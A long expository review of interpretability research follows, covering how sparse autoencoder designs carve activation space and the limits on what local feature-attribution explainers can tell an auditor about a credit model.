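| TopK | Cones with a common tip | Concepts lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions |

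TopK's assumption about dimensions comes from using the same k for every activation. Since k directions span at most k dimensions, a k that suits a two-dimensional concept is far too small for a sixty-dimensional one.

Real models seem to violate both kinds of assumption. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the truth of a statement varied along one direction and the days of the week formed a circle in two dimensions. Other concepts depend on the length of the activation as well as its direction.

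### Four experiments

The team tested the argument on two artificial datasets and then on activations from two networks.

**Six clusters in a plane.** The first dataset has six round clusters of points, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternating between distance 3 and distance 1. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. Each cluster served as a concept for SAEs with 128 units.

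The team scored units by F1, which is high only if most of the points that activate the unit belong to the concept (precision) and most of the concept's points activate the unit (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one. Some loss was unavoidable because even the best half-plane for an inner cluster also takes in one outer cluster, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A half-plane that takes in two outer clusters scores 0.5.

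TopK's result is harder to reconcile with the argument. The six clusters lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions, which satisfies both of TopK's assumptions, yet its scores were mediocre on inner and outer clusters alike. Hindupur and colleagues report that it learned to represent all the data with two units. Two directions are enough to describe a plane, and the smallest k they tested was 4, so nothing in the loss favoured separate units for separate clusters. TopK also had a lower reconstruction error than the other designs. A suitable encoder evidently makes good units possible but doesn't guarantee them, because the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity.

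The second dataset has 128 dimensions and contains five clusters, whose dimensions are 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU activated more units for higher-dimensional clusters and, in most settings, explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly every cluster.

The experiment locates TopK's limit only roughly, because k doubled from one run to the next and no run used a k between 64 and 128. In a round cluster with 126 dimensions, any 101 of them hold 80% of the variance, and 101 falls in that gap. The limit also depends on applying k to each input separately. BatchTopK, a variant described in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), picks the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more units than others.

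**A formal grammar.** Next, the team trained a two-layer transformer on sentences generated from a simplified English grammar. The concepts were parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, which formed clusters of different dimensions in the transformer's activations. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring its reconstruction error below 5%. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech.

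The last experiment used DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and photographs from ten classes, such as churches and golf balls. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied by class. In all three designs, units for different classes were often active together.

These ten classes never overlap, so a unit for a concept that several classes share can score poorly. For example, a unit for grass might be active on photographs of both dogs and golf balls, and would get a low F1 for each class even if DINOv2 uses grass as a concept. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only concepts that exclude one another.

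### An encoder based on distance

The team then designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), an SAE for the two properties that existing designs handle badly. Concepts without a flat boundary require units whose regions can take other shapes, and concepts of different dimension require the number of active units to vary.

Each SpaDE unit has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies each squared distance by −λ (here a scale learned in training) and applies sparsemax to the resulting scores. Sparsemax is a relative of softmax that can return exact zeros. It replaces the scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1.

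Suppose the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and λ is 1. Multiplying the distances by −λ gives scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −2. Sparsemax adds the same number to every score and sets negative results to zero, using the number that makes the total 1. Here that number is 0.8, and the results are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With the same distances and a λ of 5, only the nearest unit would be active. If all three distances were equal, each unit would get 1/3. The number of active units depends on the activation's position as well as on λ.

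Squared distances might seem to make SpaDE very different from a ReLU SAE, but multiplying them out shows how close the two are. For a prototype w,

−λ‖x − w‖² = −λ‖x‖² + 2λ(w · x) − λ‖w‖²

The first term is the same for every unit, so it has no effect on sparsemax. The second is linear in x, and the third is a constant. As long as the same units stay active, SpaDE works exactly like a ReLU SAE, but its weights change when the set of active units changes. Each unit's region is a patch near its prototype with several flat sides, whereas a ReLU unit's region has one.

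In the first experiment, SpaDE's best units scored an F1 of 1 on both inner and outer clusters. In the second, the number of active units matched each cluster's dimension almost exactly at one setting. On the grammar, SpaDE's best units again scored 1, although the comparison favoured the other designs because the team fixed SpaDE's penalty in advance but reported the best results from a range of settings for the others. On the photographs, SpaDE had the highest F1 in every class and a perfect score in four classes.

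These gains depend on a new assumption, that straight-line (Euclidean) distance separates the concepts. The round clusters in the first two experiments fit this assumption well. A concept that stretches along a line, such as temperature from freezing to boiling, would probably need a chain of SpaDE units. Even on the six clusters, SpaDE split one cluster into two groups. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing an encoder around known properties of the data and don't claim it is the best SAE.

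Later comparisons also found no overall winner. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) tested several designs on three image networks, and none led on every measure. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight SAEs, including SpaDE, on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. The task was to detect illegal moves from how far the representation shifts between consecutive moves. The raw activations gave an AUROC of about 0.68. The best SAE, at about 0.75, was a gated design, which uses a separate step to decide which units are active. This task doesn't test whether units match concepts, but the result shows that SpaDE's advantage needn't carry over to other tasks.

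### Concepts on curved surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously. In the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week, years, colours and temperatures lie on curves or curved surfaces. The model appears to use these shapes. When the team gradually moved an activation from the position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

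An SAE can represent such a shape in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when the same small group of units describes the whole shape. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so two directions can in principle describe every day of the week. They call it tiling when each unit covers one stretch of the circle, such as the weekend. If many units overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape, the result is dilution.

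They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about 4. A smaller k split the shapes across unrelated units, and a larger k diluted them.

They then trained five designs on Llama's activations: the standard ReLU SAE, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which learns broad and fine features together. On average, reconstructing a shape took far more units than it had dimensions, so the SAEs had spread it across more units than it needed. In the shape that represents calendar years, many units responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

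The study supports the 2025 account of the encoders. In plots for the days of the week, TopK's units divide the space by angle, while the standard SAE's units divide it with flat boundaries. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Fel and Lubana worked on both.

However, a mismatch between an SAE and the activations does not necessarily hide a concept. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their curves somewhere, even if no single unit shows them. Bhalla and colleagues recovered several shapes by grouping units according to which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The groups included ones for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They call the method unreliable because many units respond to a mixture of things.

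SpaDE wasn't among the five designs. Its units are designed to cover small patches, so it would presumably divide a curve among many units rather than capture it as a whole. That would suit a researcher who wants one unit for "Wednesday", but not one who wants a description of the whole week.

### Combining units

Each F1 score in the 2025 experiments measures a single unit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study what several units can do together in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of examples and count a combination of units as active only when all its units are active.

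Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For ReLU SAEs and a finite set of examples, they prove that:

- one unit can separate a concept if and only if the concept's hull doesn't overlap the hull of all the other points
- a combination of units can separate it if and only if the concept's hull contains none of the other points

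Among the six clusters from 2025, the inner cluster at 60 degrees sits between outer clusters at 0 and 120 degrees. It lies within the hull of the other points, so a single ReLU unit can't isolate it, as Hindupur and colleagues say. But one unit's half-plane, facing 30 degrees, can include this cluster and the outer one at 0 degrees, and a second unit's half-plane, facing 90 degrees, can include this cluster and the one at 120 degrees. Only the inner cluster activates both units, so a ReLU SAE can isolate it.

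Zhang and colleagues tested this on trained SAEs. The table shows F1 scores for eight artificial clusters, activations from DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2), and embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews.

| Concept | Encoder | One unit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven units) |
| Surrounded cluster | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 (three units) |
| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five units) |
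| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three units) |

The cluster scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they are optimistic. The team also used the concept labels to choose which units to combine. Someone who wants to discover unknown concepts has no such labels, so they would have to look at units one at a time or group them another way.

There are some concepts that no combination of ReLU units can isolate. For example, "extreme reviews" might include very positive and very negative reviews, at opposite ends of a line. Neutral reviews lie between the two groups, inside their convex hull, so any combination that covers both groups also covers the neutral reviews.

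TopK units are more flexible because they compete: only the k largest activations are kept. For 12 of the 15 image and review concepts, a single TopK unit had the best score across both encoders. This supports the 2025 argument that competition allows regions with more varied shapes.

Zhang and colleagues also give a small example that corrects the claim about angles. Suppose k is 2 and three units have the scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first unit is active at x = 2, where the scores are 1, 4 and 0, but not at x = 0.5, where they are 1, 2.5 and 1.5. Both points lie in the same direction from zero, so the region where the first unit is active isn't a cone. Unlike the scores in the 2025 analysis, these include constants. The assumption that concepts lie at different angles therefore applies to TopK encoders only if they have no such constants.

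A low F1 can also mean that the SAE has learned a concept people don't have a word for. The team searched 36 published SAEs of the language model Gemma 2 2B for units that represent a token's first letter. The chosen unit's region closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and units like it seemed to represent something closer to "this letter near the start".

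### Resemblance to the no-free-lunch theorem

The 2025 argument resembles the theorem that Han and colleagues proved for surrogates. In both, someone chooses a restricted class before fitting, and the result can be poor if the object of study lies outside that class. For Han and colleagues the class contains surrogate models, and for SAEs it contains the regions in which units can be active.

Hindupur and colleagues derive the shapes of the regions, argue that a unit for one concept needs a region of the right shape, and support this with experiments, but they don't prove a no-free-lunch theorem. They don't prove that every SAE must fail on some concept or give a minimum size for the failure, and their result doesn't involve neighbourhoods. They compare it instead with earlier proofs that no method can reliably recover the hidden factors behind a dataset without assumptions about how those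 factors produced the data.

Such assumptions are necessary because different sets of concepts can produce the same activations. Suppose two independent concepts vary along perpendicular axes with the same normal distribution. The activations form a round cloud, and rotating both axes by the same angle gives the same cloud. An SAE could therefore rebuild every activation perfectly with the wrong axes. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) state the hidden assumptions of SAEs explicitly, as claims about how concepts are distributed, and prove general conditions under which only one set of concepts fits the activations, apart from simple changes such as relabelling.

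Zhang and colleagues define the closest equivalent to d(f, G), the distance from the surrogate class. For combinations of ReLU units, their measure is the smallest possible mismatch between a concept and any convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Adding more units can't reduce the error below this minimum. Like d(f, G), it is zero for a concept that belongs to the class. Calculating it requires knowing which activations belong to the concept, which is often what a researcher trains an SAE to find out.

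## Models about which little is known in advance

Unlike researchers who train SAEs, an outside auditor who checks a lender usually can't look inside the model. Suppose she can send made-up applications to the lender's model, read the scores and run an explainer, but knows only that the model is flexible, such as a neural network. In the earlier cases, knowing that a model was linear, additive or a shallow tree helped to determine what its explanations meant. Two groups of researchers have proved that without this kind of knowledge, an explanation can reveal surprisingly little.

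### Two lenders with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the reference data.
- A method is linear if, for an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

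SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients on reasonably smooth models. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't.

Together, the two properties allow only one attribution for each feature of an additive model. It is the value of the feature's term for this input, minus the average of that term over the reference data.

Two hypothetical lenders score applicants only on income, again in tens of thousands of dollars. Lender A's score equals the income. Lender B runs a subsidised scheme for people on modest incomes. Its score is twice the income up to an income of 3, and 12 minus twice the income above that.

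| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

An applicant with an income of 4 scores 4 at both lenders. With zero as the reference, every complete and linear method gives her income an attribution of 4 − 0 = 4 at both. But between incomes of 3 and 5, lender A's score rises with income and lender B's falls. If she raised her income toward 5 because the attribution was positive, her score at lender B would fall.

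The attribution of 4 is correct as a contribution, but it doesn't determine how the score changes near her actual income, because the score can turn at any income between 0 and 4.

The general proof builds such models on demand. Fix any behaviour between 3 and 5, then continue the model below 3 with a straight line of slope β. The score at zero income is f(3) − 3β, so the attribution is

f(4) − f(3) + 3β

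and some β will produce any attribution we like. For lender A, f(4) − f(3) is 1, so β = 1 gives an attribution of 4. For lender B it is −2, so β = 2 also gives 4. If lender A's model instead had a slope of −1 below 3, it would behave exactly as before near the applicant, but her attribution would be −2.

The proof assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the region the auditor is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes functions with bends like these. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so they easily satisfy the second assumption. Linear models have no bends, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

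### Random guessing as a statistical test

The auditor must choose between two hypotheses about the score's behavior from 3 to 5, that it matches lender A's or that it matches lender B's. She sees only the attribution, and she may flip a coin if she is unsure.

Bilodeau's team uses two numbers to measure how well a person can use an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a model. Specificity is the person's lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis across all models where it is true. Sensitivity is their lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis across all models where the second is true. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1.

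According to the theorem, specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1 for a complete and linear method, however the auditor uses the attribution. To prove this with the two lenders, let p be the auditor's probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when she sees an attribution of 4. She sees 4 at both lenders, so she is right about lender A with probability 1 − p and about lender B with probability p. Specificity and sensitivity are the lowest such probabilities over all models, so they are at most 1 − p and p, which add up to 1.

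The same argument works for any two behaviours near the input. One behaviour might be that the output doesn't depend on the feature at all, which a doctor would want to know about a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. The theorem may not cover that example, because the proof requires features with more than a few possible values and a criterion has only two, applied or not applied.

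Specificity and sensitivity both depend on the worst model in each group, so the theorem doesn't imply that the auditor will be wrong half the time. The paper therefore adds a result about averages, using the models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The paper claims that if the average of xⁿ over the reference data is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution for the input x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope there for 25% to 50% of these models.

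However, the proof drops a term, the average of x over the reference data, so it works only when that average is zero. For n = 2 and a single reference at x = 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models, because a reference so close to the input leaves little room for the model's output to change direction between them.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether trained networks behave better than the theorem's worst case. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network.

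To find the correct answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tried to predict two things from the attributions:

- whether raising the feature gives a higher output, on average, than lowering it, which is what an applicant wants to know
- whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, which is the question about the watermark

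SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some but not all of the tabular tasks. The team's version of LIME adds noise to the features, so it is C-LIME. The two studies agree on these three methods, which are among those Han and colleagues recommend for continuous features.

The team reports similar results for changes of up to half the feature's range, which suggests that the test does not favour gradients merely because its changes are small. The choice of reference also affected integrated gradients, which usually did worse with zeros (the feature averages in these data) than with each feature's lowest value. An auditor could not have known in advance which reference would work better.

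On images, all five explainers did about as well as guessing. This may be partly because the team treated each pixel as a feature and fitted LIME's slopes for hundreds of pixels to only 100 noisy copies of the image. That doesn't explain why plain gradients failed, since they need no samples. They may have failed because a confident classifier's output hardly moves when a single pixel changes. When the team changed a feature by less than 1% of its range, rounding sometimes left the output exactly the same.

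### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau's team proposes stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If the auditor wants to know whether another $5,000 would raise the applicant's score, she can enter an income of 4.5. Lender A's model returns 4.5 and lender B's returns 3, so she has her answer without an explainer.

Questions about a whole range of changes are harder, because the output could have a narrow spike between the inputs she tries. To rule this out, she needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and she asks whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01 or more. A peak of that height would also raise the output at every input less than 0.01 away, so three queries, at increases of 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042, are enough to detect it.

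With ten features that can all change at once, the same grid needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries, and with twenty it needs about 3.5 billion. According to the paper, roughly 20,000 random queries give a 90% chance of detection with ten features, but its formula assumes that the peak lies well inside the region. If the peak is in a corner, a random query is about a thousand times less likely to land near it. The paper also proves that no method that relies only on queries can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

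Direct querying works well for questions about one or two features, which is mostly what applicants have, but it is a poor way to search for unknown problems in a model with hundreds of features.

It also requires access to the model. Outsiders may have only the decisions and explanations a lender chooses to give them, and the lender could have made up the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies users who pool their decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this check needs.

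### What an explanation rules out

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients doesn't cover them. Bilodeau's team claims that plain gradients always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as the region is small enough. But in the proof, the size of the region depends on the model, and an auditor who doesn't know the model has to choose the size in advance. However small she makes the region, some smooth function is flat at the applicant's income but has a bump elsewhere in the region.

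Günther, Szabados and colleagues develop a general theory of this problem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025; also appeared as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). They start with the class of all functions the auditor considers possible. She first learns the applicant's score, which rules out every function that gives that applicant a different score. The explanation then rules out every function that doesn't fit it. The explanation is informative if this second step lowers the complexity of the remaining set.

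They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. To calculate it:

1. Draw some inputs at random and flip a coin for each to label it +1 or −1.
2. For each function in the set, multiply its output by the label at every input and average the results. Keep the highest average.
3. Repeat with new inputs and labels, and average the highest values.

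If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a set that can fit any labels and 0 for a set with only one function, because the coin flips match that function's outputs as often as they don't.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the auditor knows that the model is a straight line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1. For one random input x, the best line has slope 1 or −1 and scores |x|, which averages 0.5. A gradient explanation leaves only one possible line, so the complexity falls from 0.5 to 0.

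If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation. A function can have the required slope at x = 0 and still curve enough to fit any label at the next input.

Counting the excluded functions would be a less useful measure. On a decision tree, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees that split at exactly the applicant's income. Moving such a split by a cent makes the tree consistent with the gradient again, so the auditor has learned nothing useful. An "explanation" that just repeats the applicant's score is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out nothing new.

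### Simple classes and certified regions

Günther's team applies the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 3 and more than two years in the job", together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
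|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for most cases | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for all cases | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
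| The nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

The result for gradients has a simple proof. Suppose a function gives the applicant the right score, and we replace it with the true model inside a tiny ball around her. If the ball contains none of the random inputs, the altered function fits the labels exactly as well as before and has the right gradient at her point. To prevent this, the class needs a limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, as well as on the slope itself, because a limited slope can still change abruptly.

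SHAP's failure on deep trees is less obvious because SHAP uses the model's outputs across the whole dataset. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can give each random input its own tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, and use the rest of the input space to match the SHAP values. The same construction works for additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP recovers the contributions of additive models exactly.

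This proof assumes that features vary continuously, so no two people have the same value for any feature. In a real credit dataset, many applicants have the same number of children or the same type of job. The random inputs therefore share values with the applicant, and the argument doesn't apply directly.

Two rows of the table have no negative result. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the decision for a whole region, and so does the nearest counterfactual, because no closer input can have a different decision. Both are informative even on very large classes of models. But counterfactual software usually looks for a nearby input with a different decision and doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

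A gradient can come with a similar guarantee that it changes by no more than a stated amount within a certain distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, whatever their curvature elsewhere. Someone still has to establish the guarantee, and methods that certify a region around an explanation can need many queries.

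A serious weakness of the definition is that any reduction in complexity counts as informative. Suppose the slope for income is 3 and can change by at most β for each $10,000. Another $10,000 then changes the applicant's score by between 3 − β/2 and 3 + β/2 points. With β = 0.5, her score rises by between 2.75 and 3.25 points, which is useful for her to know. With β = 20, the change could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 13, but the gradient still counts as informative under the definition. The paper acknowledges this and leaves measuring the amount of information to future work.

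### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is about a single model and a single surrogate, while the two newer results are about what one can learn from an explanation when many models are possible.

| Result | Fixed | Varied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | One model and one fitted surrogate | The neighbourhood | On some neighbourhood, the surrogate's largest loss is at least d(f, G) |
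| Bilodeau and colleagues | The input, the region around it and the attribution | The model | Models with the same attribution can behave differently in the region |
| Günther and colleagues | The input, its output and its explanation | The functions that remain possible | On large classes, these functions can still fit random labels as well as before |

The theorem about attributions doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, as lenders A and B show. SHAP's surrogate only has to predict the score with income present or absent, and it does so exactly for both lenders. The distance from the surrogate class is therefore zero, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't guarantee any error, yet the attribution can't distinguish the two models. Conversely, the theorem about attributions doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME, which the no-free-lunch theorem covers.

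Bilodeau and colleagues argue that their result is more damaging than that of Han's team because it shows that explainers fail in the exact region of interest, rather than just somewhere. That is fair if the region of interest is a small area around the input. But SHAP fits its surrogate on a neighbourhood that includes the reference, and it makes no mistake about either lender on that neighbourhood.

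An explanation's informativeness is distinct from its error. A straight line with tiny, steep wiggles is very close to the class of linear surrogates, so the no-free-lunch theorem's lower bound on the error is almost zero. But the gradient at any one point mostly reflects the wiggles, and Günther's team proves that it is uninformative for this class of models. For the parabola x², every straight line has a large error somewhere between −2 and 2, but the gradient is informative to someone who already knows that the model is quadratic and has bounded coefficients.

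An informative explanation can also fail to answer the auditor's question. Suppose she knows that the score never changes by more than 2 points per $10,000. She can then infer from the attribution of 4 that someone with no income scores 0, which narrows down the scores of people who earn very little. But the limit holds for both lenders, so she still can't tell whether the applicant's score rises or falls with income.

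### Trained models and worst cases

The best reply to both results is that training doesn't produce worst-case functions. Goldblum's team made a similar point about the classical no-free-lunch theorems, and the small networks that Han's team trained on home-credit data were barely more accurate than logistic regression.

Some evidence supports the reply. Bilodeau's team found that local explainers often did much better than guessing on its tabular networks, which it suspects are quite simple. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) found that LIME and SHAP can fail even on logistic regressions, but LIME was very robust overall. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, but aren't entirely reassured by it, because a class that contains accurate image classifiers must still be quite complex, and limiting curvature may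 not make explanations useful in practice.

Other evidence goes against it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on the same trained networks, including the tabular ones. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that local Shapley values and LIME don't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact calculations and independent features.

The reply therefore seems much stronger for gradients than for SHAP and integrated gradients. A gradient misleads an applicant only if the model bends sharply close to her. SHAP can mislead her about the direction of an effect if the model's output reverses direction just once between the reference value and hers. Lender B's model has such a reversal for a sensible reason, and so would a health model in which very low and very high body weight are both dangerous.

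### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explainers are appropriate under the Act, because nobody can deduce anything tangible from their output unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which two members of the team co-wrote, had already argued that such explainers don't serve legal duties to explain when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. The new results extend this concern to honest providers.

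This inference goes slightly beyond what the mathematics shows. Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision, and a list of contributions might supply those without revealing how the model treats anyone else. But the list would be a bad basis for advice on what to change.

The rules for this group of high-risk systems have also been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Another firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date may not have changed. But Section 1 defines high-risk systems, so the right in Article 86 may have little to apply to before December 2027.

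## Fitting the explainer to the model

An auditor who knows little about a model won't learn much from a single explanation of it, but she can often test the model before choosing an explainer. An adaptive explainer does this automatically, testing the model before it sets its surrogate class, neighbourhood or loss.

Researchers have adapted explainers by hand to families of models. TreeSHAP is designed for tree models, SLALOM is designed for attention models, SPEX looks for a few strong interactions, and SpaDE applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoders. Software that picks an explainer for a given model also exists. A full procedure that starts with a user's question and ends with a surrogate model whose error is known is only a proposal.

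### Choosing by the type of input

The advice of Han and colleagues to match the explainer to the type of feature leaves a gap for features like the number of children. They suggest that users fill it by building a new explainer from the four choices that define local function approximation. For an applicant with three children, those choices might be:

- surrogate class: linear formulas
- noise: −1, 0 or 1, all equally likely
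- operation: addition
- loss: squared error

For an applicant with three children, this explainer compares the model's output with its outputs for two and four children. Real credit data usually mix continuous features, yes/no features and counts, so an explainer for them would need noise suited to each column.

Their example of a new explainer is SparseSmoothGrad, for someone who wants slopes for only a few features. It takes SmoothGrad's loss and adds a penalty for every slope that isn't zero. With an adjustable penalty λ, the loss is

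the average of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖² + λ × the number of non-zero slopes in w

A direct formula gives the solution for a linear surrogate, although Han and colleagues write that there isn't one. Without the penalty, the best value for each slope is its average over the noisy copies, m, which is SmoothGrad's value. Setting the slope to zero adds m² to the loss and removes the penalty λ. The best surrogate therefore keeps m when m² is larger than λ and sets the slope to zero otherwise.

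SparseSmoothGrad is SmoothGrad with the small slopes deleted, which makes it easier to read and slightly less faithful. In the original loan model, SmoothGrad's slopes were 3 for income, 4 for years and −4 for debt. With λ = 10, income drops out because 3² is less than 10. If the lender measured debt in thousands of dollars, the slope for debt would be −0.4 and debt would drop out too. None of the paper's three experiments uses SparseSmoothGrad.

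The four choices are a useful checklist, but the advice about input types depends only on the inputs, so following it leads to the same explainer for a linear model and a deep network.

### A procedure for one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that LIME could estimate its own fidelity and use the estimate to choose a surrogate class. A procedure along these lines could have six steps:

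1. State the question and turn it into a neighbourhood. "What would another $1,000 do?" calls for small changes to income, while "What difference did my guarantor make?" calls for removing the guarantor.
2. Probe the model on that neighbourhood. Compare slopes at nearby points to find curves and jumps, change features in pairs to find interactions, and check in the data which features go together.
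3. Fit the simplest surrogate class that could answer the question, usually a linear formula.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on fresh altered inputs that played no part in the fit.
5. If the error is above a limit set in advance, add whatever the probes suggest, such as a curve, a threshold or an interaction, and go back to step 3.
6. Report the surrogate together with its error on a last set of altered inputs, which played no part in steps 3 to 5. If no readable surrogate meets the limit, decline to explain.

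Steps 3, 4 and 6 use separate sets of inputs, as is standard in machine learning, and Han and colleagues recommend the same split for explainers. To their knowledge, no implementation of LIME used it in 2022, so LIME could fit a small number of altered inputs closely and be wrong about the rest.

### A guarantor and a house

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for having a guarantor, one for owning a home and four more for having both. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is

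f = x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂

An applicant with both wants to know how each affects her score. The neighbourhood is all four combinations of "yes" and "no", each equally likely.

The test for an interaction is to add the scores for "both" and "neither" and subtract the other two, which here gives 6 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 4. An additive model always gives zero.

The simplest surrogate is additive. Scores average 3.5 with a guarantor and 0.5 without, so the best weight for a guarantor is 3. The weight for a home is also 3, and the best constant is −1.

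| Guarantor | Home | Model | Additive surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 1, compared with a variance of 5.5 in the scores, so the surrogate accounts for about 82% of the variation. That may be enough for a rough overview, but not if one point decides who gets a loan. Adding an interaction term gives weights of 1, 1 and 4 and reduces the error to zero.

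With the extra term, the reader can act on the explanation. The additive surrogate gives everyone 3 points for having a guarantor, but the model gives 1 point to someone who doesn't own a home and 5 to someone who does, so 3 is wrong for both. A tenant who found a guarantor because of the surrogate's explanation would gain 1 point instead of the 3 she expected.

What the reader loses is a single number for each feature. She can't read off the value of a guarantor any more without also knowing about the home. The weights are also harder to interpret, because they depend on how the explainer codes the answers. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the same function becomes

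2 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂ + s₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the recoded features. Both formulas are exact, but the interaction has the largest weight in the first and the smallest in the second.

The example also shows why step 4 needs fresh inputs. If the explainer never tries "yes, yes", the formula x₁ + x₂ fits the other three combinations perfectly but predicts 2 for our applicant, whose actual score is 6.

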